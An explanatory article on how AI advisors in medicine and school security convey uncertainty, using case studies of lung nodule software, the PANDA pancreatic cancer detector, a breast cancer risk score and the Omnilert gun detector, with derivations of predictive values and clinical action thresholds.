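# How an AI advisor should convey uncertainty when its output can trigger risky interventions

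## What happens between an AI's finding and an intervention?

People now use AI systems to help decide whether someone needs a scan, a biopsy, an operation or an ambulance. Some of these systems read medical images and give a score, while others are language models that answer questions from patients or doctors in prose. Both kinds are AI advisors if a person uses their output to decide whether to act. An advisor's finding is whatever it reports about a case, such as a score, a label or a recommendation. An intervention is an action that a finding can trigger.

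Advisors are often uncertain, and their errors can send a healthy person to surgery or leave a cancer to grow. How an advisor conveys its uncertainty therefore matters, and so does what happens to that uncertainty afterwards, because a finding usually passes through several people, forms and rules before anyone intervenes.

In an invented example, a 67-year-old former smoker has a chest CT scan after a fall. The radiologist looks for broken ribs, while software checks the same images and flags a 12 mm nodule, a small round spot in the lung. In practice, according to the American Medical Association's *AI, teamwork turn incidental findings into lifesaving diagnoses*, such a patient goes onto a shared tracking list, staff apply a published guideline, and a panel of specialists reviews the cases that need it.

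Most such spots are harmless. *Automated triage to a virtual lung nodule clinic* reports that nodules appear on about a third of chest CTs and that more than 95% are benign. Larger nodules are more likely to be cancer. In *Resource Utilization and Timeliness of Care*, Zhou, Habib and colleagues (2026) followed 23,789 Californian patients whose scans incidentally showed a nodule of 9 to 30 mm, and 9.9% of them had lung cancer. That share is the base rate, the proportion of the people assessed who have the condition. It was 5.7% for nodules up to 15 mm, 12.2% for former smokers, and 32.8% where the radiologist had noted a spiky edge. The invented patient belongs to at least two of those groups, so more than one estimate of the chance of cancer is defensible even before the software gives a score.

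### From score to label

*Real-world before-and-after evaluation of AI support for lung cancer diagnosis* (Lee, Borah and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial program that scores each nodule from 1 to 10. A score of 7 doesn't necessarily mean a 70% chance of cancer, and a doctor can't convert it to a probability without having seen how the scores corresponded to diagnoses. Many systems replace the number with a category. In lung screening, the category directly determines how soon and how intensively doctors follow up (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*).

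Humpherys and Jones (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Risk*, call the step "hardening". Their example, with hypothetical numbers, is a patient with chest discomfort. A model puts 52% on acid reflux, 18% on muscle pain, 18% on acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one), 8% on a clot in the lung and 4% on a tear in the aorta. Reflux is the likeliest diagnosis, so a system that passes on only its top label passes on "reflux". People who really have reflux face a 0.1% risk of death or cardiac arrest within 30 days. To get this patient's risk, one multiplies the probability of each diagnosis by the risk that goes with it, and adds up the results:

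| Diagnosis | Probability | 30-day risk for people who have it | Contribution to this patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 52% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Muscle pain | 18% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 18% | 15% | 2.7% |
| Clot in the lung | 8% | 10% | 0.8% |
| Tear in the aorta | 4% | 50% | 2.0% |

The contributions add up to 5.6%, more than fifty times the figure for reflux. The aortic tear accounts for over a third of the total, despite its 4% probability.

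Hardening discards the 30% chance of a serious cause, and no later step can recover that information. It can also lead people to treat a patient who probably has reflux as if the diagnosis were certain. A hospital could correct this misreading without using probabilities by recording the outcomes of patients labeled "reflux", since that group includes patients whose heart attacks the model missed.

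The weighted sum requires that the model's probabilities match reality and that the risk within each diagnosis not vary from patient to patient. The second condition fails for a frail 85-year-old with a lung clot, and Humpherys and Jones show that when it fails, the sum can do worse than a well-chosen label. Their case for passing on the probabilities seems stronger than the case for trusting any one formula.

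Some uncertainty disappears even earlier, in training. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells. Specialists disagree about borderline cells, and when developers settle the disagreement by majority vote, the model learns from labels that omit it. The finished model may assign 52% to "plasma cell" and 48% to another type, report only "plasma cell", and so push a patient towards a diagnosis of multiple myeloma and chemotherapy. The diagnosis requires plasma cells to make up at least 10% of the marrow, so one cell would not decide it, but reporting many borderline cells this way could.

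### From the report to the operating room

A clinician now reads the finding, and its wording can exaggerate a risk or hide it. On the scale radiologists use to grade prostate MRI scans, the middle grade means that significant cancer is "equivocal" and the next grade up means that it is "likely". According to *Potential miscommunication of risk*, the actual chances are 11% and 37%. More detail does not necessarily help. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore information about uncertainty if it is too complex or fits badly into their working day, and treat the output as simply correct or incorrect.

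Each handover can make a finding sound more certain. Doctors call this diagnosis momentum. Relias Media's *A Catalogue of Cognitive Dispositions to Respond* describes how a possibility becomes definite as it passes through patients, paramedics, nurses and physicians. For the patient with the nodule, a 7 out of 10 might become "suspicious nodule" in the report, "probable lung cancer" in the referral letter and "the lung cancer patient" on the phone.

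The finding may also go to another program. *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, a 2026 paper, tested AI agents that act on the output of an image model and found that whether an agent could use the uncertainty depended on the form in which it received it. The paper recommends keeping the arithmetic in the image model and giving the agent a calibrated decision. This is in tension with the advice to preserve probabilities, although Humpherys and Jones accept that one properly calculated risk is enough when the outcome and the decision are fixed in advance.

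In the United States, an insurer may have to approve the next scan. Humpherys and Jones imagine a rule under which the insurer pays for imaging when the 30-day risk is at least 2%. The chest-pain patient qualifies at 5.6%, but the request form lists a diagnosis code, and the insurer would refuse if it used the risk for "reflux" instead. It would also refuse if the rule required a serious diagnosis to be more likely than not, because the probability of one is 30%.

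Follow-up after a finding is uneven in practice. Zhou and colleagues found no follow-up imaging on record for 36.7% of their patients. Yet half of the needle biopsies, two thirds of the bronchoscopies (examinations of the airways with a flexible camera) and a fifth of the chest operations were done on people who did not have lung cancer. Doctors biopsy to find out whether a patient has cancer, so a benign result does not in itself make the biopsy a mistake. The figures are from 2006 to 2016, and no AI read the scans, so they describe the system that an AI advisor's finding enters.

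*Baseline results from the Norwegian radiology-led lung cancer screening pilot* (Mahovkic, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) reports how many of 1,005 smokers and former smokers reached each step from first scan to surgery, also without AI. After the first scan, 139 people were due a repeat scan within six months. In all, 39 had further scans to look for spread, 28 saw a lung specialist, 25 had a needle biopsy, 23 were diagnosed with lung cancer and 20 had surgery. Eight of the 31 biopsies caused a collapsed lung, and one of those needed a drain. Patients also help decide what follows a finding. In *Independent Predictors Associated with Patient Refusal of Invasive Diagnostic Procedures*, 60 of 479 people with a positive scan refused the invasive tests that their doctors recommended.

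Some of these steps are easier to reverse than others. A repeat scan commits the patient to very little and a collapsed lung usually heals, but a removed piece of lung does not grow back. Surgeons sometimes operate on a suspicious nodule without a biopsy first, and in *Validation of robotic resection without preoperative diagnosis* 17% of such nodules proved benign. The effects of waiting can also be irreversible. The Norwegian radiologists overlooked one cancer at the first scan, and 11 months later it was locally advanced.

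Adding an AI advisor can lead more people to an intervention. When three US clinics adopted the program that Lee and colleagues studied, the number of patients who had an invasive procedure rose from 61 to 100 over matched periods, and cancer diagnoses rose from 37 to 48. Among patients who had a procedure, the share with a benign nodule rose from 24.6% to 35.0%. Neither the rise in cancers nor the rise in the benign share was statistically significant, the study had no control group, and the program's maker helped run it. The software also searched old reports for patients the clinics would otherwise have missed, so the scores alone cannot explain the increase in procedures.

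### What a flag means

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, so it measures how often a flag is right. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and the base rate. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the advisor flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. The base rate is the share of everyone assessed who has the disease.

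Suppose an advisor with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity assesses 10,000 people, of whom 1% have the disease.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The advisor catches 90 of the 100 cases and misses 10 (false negatives). It also flags 5% of the 9,900 healthy people, producing 495 false positives. The positive predictive value is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A flag therefore raises the probability of disease from 1% to about 15%, but the flagged person is still far more likely to be healthy than ill.

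If the same advisor assesses 10,000 people of whom 10% have the disease, it produces 900 true positives and 450 false positives, so two in three flags are right. Prevalence is the main practical difference between screening, which looks for disease in people without symptoms, and diagnosis, which investigates people who already have a symptom or an abnormal test. The patient with the nodule falls between the two.

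A probability can therefore be right in one clinic and wrong in another. Humpherys and Jones also describe a hypothetical mammography model developed where 10% of findings belong in the more suspicious of two categories. The model gives a particular image a 30% chance of belonging in that category. In a clinic where 40% of findings belong there, the correct probability for the same image is 72%.

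Published accuracy figures also depend on what counts as a correct flag or a false positive. In *Artificial intelligence in a Brazilian lung cancer screening program*, the software flagged 272 scans, and half of those flags counted as correct because radiologists also called the scan positive. Only nine of the 790 people screened had lung cancer, so at most about 3% of the flags can have identified a cancer. The Norwegian pilot's false positive rate was 11.4%, 1.7% or 0.6% of those screened, depending on whether one counts from the first suspicious nodule, the staging scans or the referral to a specialist.

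A false positive also differs from overdiagnosis, which is the detection of a real disease that would never have caused harm, such as a tumour that grows so slowly that the patient would have died of something else first. Further tests can expose a false positive, but they confirm an overdiagnosed cancer, and the patient then goes through treatment with nothing to gain from it. The 90 true positives in the table above include any overdiagnosed people, so a higher positive predictive value does not guarantee less needless treatment.

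### Two sources of uncertainty

A stated probability of 50% can have two different causes. The case itself may be ambiguous, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a scar and an early cancer can look alike to any reader on a single scan. The model may also have seen too few cases like this one, which is called epistemic uncertainty, perhaps because the patient comes from a region where a fungal infection leaves nodules that were rare in the training data. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) suggests that the clinician evaluate further when the case is ambiguous, and treats a gap in the model's knowledge as a reason for the advisor to give no estimate.

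More training data removes only part of a model's epistemic uncertainty. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applied them all to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in which patients they were trained on, the estimates for one person typically spanned 22 percentage points with 400 training patients and 4 points with 10,000. When the statistical method, the tumour measurement and the hospital supplying the data also varied, the estimates still spanned 39 points on average with 10,000 training patients, drawn from synthetic data. About 11% of those models put a patient on the other side of the 10% risk threshold for surgery from the majority.

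These models performed well when judged across all the patients. Barreñada and colleagues accept that this justifies using such a tool, because decisions improve on average. But a single patient's number depends heavily on choices that the patient and the doctor never see.

An advisor's designers can influence this process at four points. They choose what probability it states, which helps only if the stated probabilities match how often the condition occurs, so that about one in ten cases rated at 10% have it. They set the threshold for raising a flag, which should depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. They decide when the advisor should abstain and who then takes over the case. They also choose the wording of the finding, which may be all that the surgeon, the insurer and the patient ever see.

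## Which risky interventions do AI findings set off, and what harm can they do?

How readily an AI advisor should flag people depends on what happens to those it flags and those it misses. AI findings can send people to an emergency department or lead doctors to withdraw life support. Four other uses show how harms arise: software for detecting pancreatic cancer, a breast cancer risk score sold to the public, software for assessing lung nodules, and cameras for detecting guns.

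### Pancreatic cancer on scans taken for other reasons

Only about 10% of people with pancreatic cancer live five years after diagnosis, largely because symptoms often appear late. Many experts advise against screening everyone, since the tests that confirm the disease, such as CT scans with contrast dye, involve large amounts of radiation. PANDA, a program from the research arm of the Chinese company Alibaba, instead examines dye-free CT scans that doctors have already ordered for other reasons. It outlines any suspected growth and gives a probability for each type.

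Wang's 2026 New York Times report, *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, describes how a hospital in Ningbo uses PANDA. Qiu Sijun, a 57-year-old retired bricklayer, went there for a routine diabetes check. Three days later Zhu Kelei, the head of the pancreatic department, phoned and asked him to return, and later removed an early tumour. Zhu's team reviews every scan that PANDA marks as high-risk and calls in the patients who need more tests. In a trial of a later version, PANDA Pro, staff also recall patients whose original scan report mentioned a pancreatic finding that nobody acted on, according to the registry entry on Syfrah.

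The Ningbo figures make it possible to follow the flags:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Scans that PANDA analysed | more than 180,000 |
| Alerts | about 1,400 |
| Alerts that doctors thought needed follow-up | about 300 |
| Pancreatic cancers found | about 24, of which 14 were early |

About one alert in 60 therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. The doctors' review removed most of the false alarms before patients were contacted, and about one in 12 of the remaining alerts was a cancer. That left up to about 275 people without cancer whom the hospital had reason to call back. Ajit Goenka, a radiologist at the Mayo Clinic, told Wang that hundreds of people may have "faced the terror of a potential pancreatic cancer diagnosis" and gone through expensive, invasive tests before learning they were healthy. The number who went through this is probably smaller, because some had other conditions and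 the hospital lacked the staff to contact everyone who needed follow-up.

These results look worse than the published accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer*, a 2026 review, cites a specificity of 99.9% from an evaluation of 20,530 patients' existing records. At that rate, 180,000 scans would produce about 180 false alarms, but Ningbo had well over 1,000 alerts that were not cancer. Some of those alerts may not have been errors, since PANDA also marks conditions such as pancreatitis, an inflammation that can need treatment. But even with a specificity of 99.9%, most flags would be wrong because the disease is so rare. If 13 in 100,000 adults have pancreatic cancer, scanning 100,000 adults would yield about 100 false positives and at most 13 true ones.

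*AI医生的“全科时代”来了*, a Chinese newspaper report (夏, 2026), gives later figures for the same hospital. By early August 2026, PANDA had analysed more than 240,000 scans and found 84 pancreatic cancers, 43 of them early, and 38 patients had had surgery intended to cure them. These figures are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because the increase is 60 cancers in roughly 60,000 scans, more than seven times the previous rate. The later count may include cancers that doctors already suspected, in which case it overstates what the software added.

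Zhu says AI saved his patients' lives. That is plausible for people whose tumours a surgeon could remove in time, but we can't tell from the evidence so far how many there were. In a Shanghai trial that the newspaper also describes, 90% of patients in the screened group were alive a year after diagnosis, against 49% in the comparison group. Survival after diagnosis rises whenever a test brings the diagnosis forward, even if the patient dies on the same day as they would have without the test. Screening also tends to find slower-growing tumours. Qiu himself had a neuroendocrine tumour, a rarer and less aggressive kind, so he might have done well with a later diagnosis too. The 2026 review found no study showing that AI in pancreatic imaging affected stage at diagnosis, rates of surgery or survival.

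After a false negative, the patient misses the chance of early surgery, but most patients are left roughly where they would have been without the software, because nobody had ordered the scan to examine the pancreas. Patients would be worse off if radiologists began to treat the absence of a flag as an all-clear. PANDA found 93% of the people with pancreatic growths in its main published test, but we can't tell from Ningbo's tally of detected cancers how many it missed there. The benefit also depends on who would otherwise have read the scan. Diane Simeone, a pancreatic surgeon in San Diego, thinks some of the tumours in the published test should have been obvious to a well-trained radiologist, which makes the tool most useful where specialists are scarce.

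### A breast cancer risk score sold to consumers

Clairity Breast uses an ordinary screening mammogram to estimate the probability that a woman will develop breast cancer within the next five years. It does not look for existing cancer. The radiologist interprets the mammogram without the software, and the percentage can then go to the patient, according to *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised Clairity Breast in 2025. When clinics began using it in early 2026, doctors could order and review the score within their existing systems (Imaging Technology News, 2026).

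Women can now also buy the test themselves. In *Even if AI can improve breast cancer risk prediction*, the health journalist Schwitzer (2026) reproduces an account of this by the family doctor Kenny Lin. Everlywell charges $249, which insurance does not cover, and does not require a doctor's order. The test classifies each woman's risk as average (under 1.7%), intermediate (1.7% to 3%) or high (over 3%). Everlywell tells buyers to take the report to their own doctor, who must then decide what to do about it.

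Official guidance gives doctors a reason to act on AI scores. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, added them to its 2026 breast cancer screening guideline. AuntMinnie's *NCCN updates breast cancer screening guidelines* explains that assessment starts at age 35, and that a five-year risk of 1.7% or more now counts as increased and can lead to extra imaging and preventive measures. The extra imaging includes MRI. AJMC (2026), a US publication on managed care, reports that use of these scores is outpacing insurance coverage and the capacity to do the scans.

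This advisor's error rate is harder to determine because the software estimates risk rather than claiming that cancer is present. Suppose it is perfectly calibrated, so that its percentages match what happens. Of 1,000 women with a 3% risk, 30 will develop breast cancer within five years. At 1.7%, 17 will. Even with correct scores, then, nearly all the women just above either cutoff would change their care when they would not have developed cancer in that time. If the software did put a woman in the wrong group, her own outcome could not reveal the error, and finding it would require following many women with similar scores.

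For women who don't go on to develop cancer, the harm begins with worry. One woman who got her score in Colorado wrote in a comment on a New York Times article that it added anxiety when she would normally have felt good about a clean mammogram. One comment can't show how common this is, but it describes a harm that can occur without a biopsy or drug. H. Gilbert Welch, a researcher at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, points out that more screening also brings more false alarms, biopsies and overdiagnosis. He would prefer a test that predicts who is likely to die of breast cancer, since treatment could help those women most.

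A low score carries a different risk. Debra Monticciolo, who chairs the American College of Radiology's breast screening leadership group, fears that women will take it as permission to skip their mammograms. If most women fall into the average group, a good share of future cancers will occur there.

The main dispute is whether acting on the score helps at all. Lin objects that nobody knows whether more accurate prediction improves outcomes that matter to patients. In earlier trials that selected women by conventional risk assessments, the preventive drugs tamoxifen and raloxifene reduced breast cancer diagnoses but not breast cancer deaths. Trials in which AI searches mammograms for existing cancers don't test whether acting on a risk prediction helps.

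The breast surgeon Elizabeth Mittendorf argues, by contrast, that once doctors know a woman is at increased risk, they can direct her to more effective screening and prevention. This is reasonable if those measures work for the women the software selects, but no trial has tested that yet. Fewer diagnoses would be a benefit even without fewer deaths, because women who never get breast cancer avoid its treatment. But if a drug halved a five-year risk of 3%, 1,000 women would have to take it and be exposed to its side effects for 15 of them to avoid a diagnosis in that time.

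### Lung nodules and the danger of the biopsy

Nodule software shows a radiologist a score or risk category, and the radiologist may then recommend anything from a repeat scan to a biopsy. Most of the findings flagged in the Brazilian screening programme were not cancer. The harm from a false positive depends heavily on how doctors then take a sample.

Doctors commonly biopsy a lung nodule in one of two ways. They can push a needle through the chest wall, guided by CT images, or steer a thin tube through the airways to the nodule, which is called navigational bronchoscopy. The randomised trial VERITAS compared the two. The complication rates below come from the trial report, *Navigational Bronchoscopy versus Transthoracic Biopsy for Lung Nodules*, and the accuracy figures come from a 2026 review, *Robotic-Assisted Bronchoscopy for Peripheral Pulmonary Lesions*.

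| | Needle through the chest wall | Navigational bronchoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 29.2% | 5.0% |
| Collapsed lung | 28.3% | 3.3% |
| Collapsed lung needing a drain or a hospital stay | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Accurate diagnosis, judged after 12 months | 73.6% | 79.0% |
| Another invasive test afterwards | 13% | 13% |

Nobody in the main analysis died within a year or had bleeding that needed treatment. The trial took place at expert centres, so the bronchoscopy results may not apply to every hospital. Larger datasets suggest somewhat lower risks for needle biopsies. *Robotic-assisted transbronchial biopsy versus computed tomography–guided transthoracic needle biopsy*, a 2026 meta-analysis, cites collapsed lung rates of 18.8% with a fine needle and 25.3% with a thicker needle that removes a core of tissue. About one patient in 20 needed a chest drain.

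A rough calculation can assume that half of needle biopsies are done on people without lung cancer, as among Zhou and colleagues' patients, and that the risks are the same for everyone. At the VERITAS rates, 100 needle biopsies would then give about 14 people without lung cancer a collapsed lung, and about six of them would need a drain or a hospital stay. With bronchoscopy, fewer than two would have a collapsed lung. A hospital can therefore make false positives much less harmful by using bronchoscopy instead, without changing the software, and a flag that is too risky at one hospital may be acceptable at another.

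In both arms of the trial, more than a fifth of the biopsies also failed to produce an accurate diagnosis, so a patient can have a biopsy, suffer a collapsed lung and still not know whether the nodule is cancer. A false negative from the software matters most when the radiologist overlooks the nodule too, or searches less carefully because the software found nothing. The cancer then has months to grow, like the one the Norwegian radiologists overlooked.

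A radiologist can in principle overrule an AI's false alarm, but patients may not accept that decision. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine they had had a lung screening scan. All of them read a radiologist's report, and most also read a finding from a fictional AI program. In one version, the AI measured a 9 mm nodule, put the risk of cancer at 5% to 15% and recommended another type of scan immediately. The radiologist measured the same nodule at 7 mm, put the risk at 1% to 2% and recommended a repeat scan in six months.

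When the radiologist wanted less testing than the AI did, participants agreed with the radiologist less than when there was no AI (4.01 versus 4.57 on a six-point scale), and 48% chose to wait six months, compared with 63% without AI. Participants also rated the radiologist lower as a provider. When the radiologist wanted more testing than the AI did, participants did not penalize the radiologist on average, although those who generally prefer less medical care objected.

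The participants were not real patients and did not know how accurate the AI was, but the result suggests that doctors have an incentive to go along with a false alarm, because patients can lose confidence in a doctor who dismisses it. An AI finding that a patient can see is therefore harder to withdraw than one that only the radiologist sees. At Ningbo, by contrast, doctors could discard about 1,100 alerts before anyone phoned a patient.

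### Cameras that look for guns

Omnilert sells software that searches security camera footage for objects resembling firearms. Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, uses it on more than 7,000 cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert's monitoring staff review any alert that passes a set threshold and forward the ones they consider credible. The school system's safety staff then confirm or cancel each alert, and call the police if they confirm it. Principals and others also receive the alerts, but only for their information, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

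On October 20, 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The school system gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police representative review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
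| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

The human check took two minutes and correctly led to the alert being cancelled, but armed police still came because the cancellation did not reach the people who acted. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, a state inspector general concluded that doing this on a phone could make a user overlook the later cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. By the time the alert reached patrol officers, it had also changed from an alert awaiting review to a report of a person with a weapon. A possible diagnosis can similarly come to be treated as more certain when one doctor passes it to another.

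Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. In their account, summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), at least six police cars pulled up and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, then handcuffed and searched them. One officer told them, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." A court has yet to rule on these claims, but if the remark is accurate, the outcome depended partly on how calmly the boys behaved. Allen's grandfather told The Banner that Allen went into therapy and avoided the benches where it happened.

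False alarms greatly outnumber real threats in this system. The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both rates apply to the same flags, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reach the schools, and fewer than four require a call to the police. Matthews points out that the rest were not all plain errors, since some were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Much of the imbalance is due to the base rate, because thousands of cameras run all day and guns in schools are rare.

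According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. A reader would naturally take that to mean that nine in ten such alerts involve a gun. That seems very unlikely because so few alerts need the police, unless most of the others had much lower scores.

All four boys are Black, and Allen's family suspects racial bias. The inspector general found no bias in the software, which analyzes objects and does not factor in a person's race. But such software could still make more mistakes with darker skin, and only error rates for each group would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather also raised the possibility of human bias, asking whether the principal would have alerted anyone if the boys had been white.

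Failing to detect a gun can be far worse. In January 2025 a student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante at Antioch High School in Nashville, where the school district also uses Omnilert. An injured student alleges in a lawsuit that the system was running but failed to identify the handgun before the shooting began. The lawsuit also accuses the company of not properly disclosing limits on what the cameras can detect, such as distance, lighting and how much of the weapon is visible. These claims are also unproven in court.

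A false alarm that brings armed officers to a child could end in a death, just as a missed gun could, so the chance of preventing a shooting does not justify unlimited false alarms. Missing a gun also makes less difference if an alert would have come too late for anyone to intervene. Baltimore County officials say that Omnilert has helped prevent bad outcomes, but their statement gives no details that would let an outsider compare the benefit with the harm.

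Schools can reduce the harm without changing the detector. The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County reconsider how many people receive alerts, move staff from text messages to Omnilert's app and train them twice a year. The boys want a court to bar the county from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. When an alert triggers the response directly, there is no human check to improve. In December 2025, a weapon detector at a Florida middle school mistook a clarinet for a gun and automatically put the school into lockdown, according to the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025).

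### How the interventions compare

These uses differ most in how much time people have to check the AI's finding, from minutes for a suspected gun to months for a breast cancer risk score.

| Use | Most invasive result of a flag | Cost of a false positive | Can it be undone? | Time to check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer on CT | Removal of part of the pancreas | Fear, a recall, more scans and possibly invasive tests | Tests mostly yes, surgery no | Days to weeks |
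| Breast cancer risk score | Biopsy, preventive drugs, or treatment of an overdiagnosed cancer | Anxiety, years of extra screening, side effects, on top of the $249 fee | A woman can stop extra screening or drugs, but not reverse surgery | Months |
| Lung nodules on CT | Needle biopsy or removal of part of a lung | A collapsed lung in up to 28% of needle biopsies | A collapsed lung usually yes, surgery no | Weeks if suspicious, about six months if low-risk |
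| Guns on camera | Armed police detaining a student | Trauma, lost trust, a risk of a shooting | Trauma can last, a death is permanent | Minutes |

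## How probable must a condition be before intervening makes sense?

A repeat scan does a healthy person far less harm than lung surgery, so doctors can justify the scan at a much lower probability of cancer. An intervention's action threshold is the probability of the condition above which intervening does more good than harm on average. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*.

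### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a person has the condition. Let B be the benefit of intervening on someone who has it, compared with leaving them alone, and let H be the harm of intervening on someone who does not have it. B and H must be in the same unit, such as weeks of healthy life.

If a doctor intervenes on many people who share the same p, a fraction p of them gain B and the rest lose H. The average gain per person is

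pB − (1 − p)H.

Intervening makes sense when this is positive. At the threshold, p\*, it is exactly zero, and solving for p gives

p\* = H / (H + B).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, known as the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a false negative is than a false positive. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) calls this ratio r and writes the same threshold as 1 / (r + 1). If a false negative is 20 times worse than a false positive, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%.

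| Cost ratio (miss to false alarm) | Action threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 to 1 | 20% |
| 9 to 1 | 10% |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% |
| 49 to 1 | 2% |
| 99 to 1 | 1% |

The table can also be read in reverse. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* points out that if a man would accept a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer but not at a lower risk, he is treating a missed cancer as four times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

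B includes only what the intervention changes. A deadly disease with no effective treatment has a small B, so its threshold is high. Overdiagnosis also shrinks B. Suppose treating a dangerous cancer gains 30 units and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm. The threshold is then 3.2%. If a third of the detected cancers would never have caused harm, and treating each of those does the patient 6 units of harm, the average benefit falls to 18 and the threshold rises to 5.3%.

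The formula needs changing when the advisor predicts a future event, as the breast cancer risk score does. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) shows that one can easily count the risk twice, once as the probability and again in the size of the benefit. The paper's alternative is to divide the harm of treatment by the proportion of events that treatment prevents. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes a side effect as bad as a heart attack in 1% of the people who take it. The threshold is a 10% risk of a heart attack (1% divided by 10%). If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

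For the breast cancer score, suppose a preventive drug halves the five-year risk and gives 1% of women a side effect as bad as the cancer. The threshold is then 2%, slightly above the 1.7% cutoff for increased risk in current US guidance. A woman who considers the side effect half as bad as the cancer would have a threshold of 1%. These two women could reasonably make different decisions with the same score.

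### A threshold for each step

Doctors rarely go straight from a flagged finding to an operation, and each step has its own harms and benefits. *Biomarkers for Lung Nodule Risk Stratification* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rule for larger solid lung nodules. If the chance of cancer is below 5%, doctors monitor the nodule with further scans. Between 5% and 65%, they often order more tests, such as a biopsy. Above 65%, the patient should go directly to surgery.

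Guidelines set a threshold even for a repeat scan. According to *Pulmonary nodules*, the Fleischner Society, which publishes guidelines on chest imaging, recommends no follow-up for low-risk patients whose nodule is under 6 mm, while the American College of Chest Physicians sets the limit at 4 mm. Gupta and colleagues put the chance of cancer for nodules under 6 mm at about 1%, so the guidelines disagree about whether a risk of roughly that size justifies another scan.

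The 65% threshold for surgery is high because the alternative is a biopsy, which would find most of the cancers and spare most people without cancer an operation. Immediate surgery therefore adds only a small benefit over doing the biopsy first. If the alternative were no treatment, the formula would imply that operating on a benign nodule is nearly twice as bad as leaving a cancer untreated.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, dealt with this by replacing the single threshold with two. Below the "testing" threshold, the doctor does nothing. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor treats without testing. Between them, the doctor tests and acts on the result. If T is the harm of the test itself, the thresholds are:

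- testing threshold = [(1 − specificity) × H + T] / [(1 − specificity) × H + sensitivity × B]
- test-treatment threshold = [specificity × H − T] / [specificity × H + (1 − sensitivity) × B]

Suppose that removing a benign nodule does 1 unit of harm, removing a cancer does 3 units of good, and a biopsy does 0.1 units of harm. If no biopsy is available, surgery makes sense above a 25% probability of cancer. If the doctor can use a biopsy with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, they should start testing at 4.4% and operate without testing only above 69%. These inputs are invented, but they show how thresholds close to the guideline's can arise even when a missed cancer is three times worse than needless surgery.

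The thresholds also depend on the quality of the test. Gupta and colleagues put the sensitivity of current lung biopsies at 70% to 90%. At 70%, the threshold for immediate surgery in this example drops to 47%, because a negative biopsy is less reassuring. If the biopsy has 90% sensitivity but does half as much harm, perhaps because the hospital uses bronchoscopy instead of a needle through the chest wall, testing becomes worthwhile at 2.6%. An advisor therefore can't use one fixed threshold for hospitals whose biopsies differ in these ways.

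These formulas assume that a test has one fixed sensitivity and specificity. Many AI advisors produce a continuous score, and the best cutoff for a positive result depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, shows that ignoring this dependence makes testing look less worthwhile than it is.

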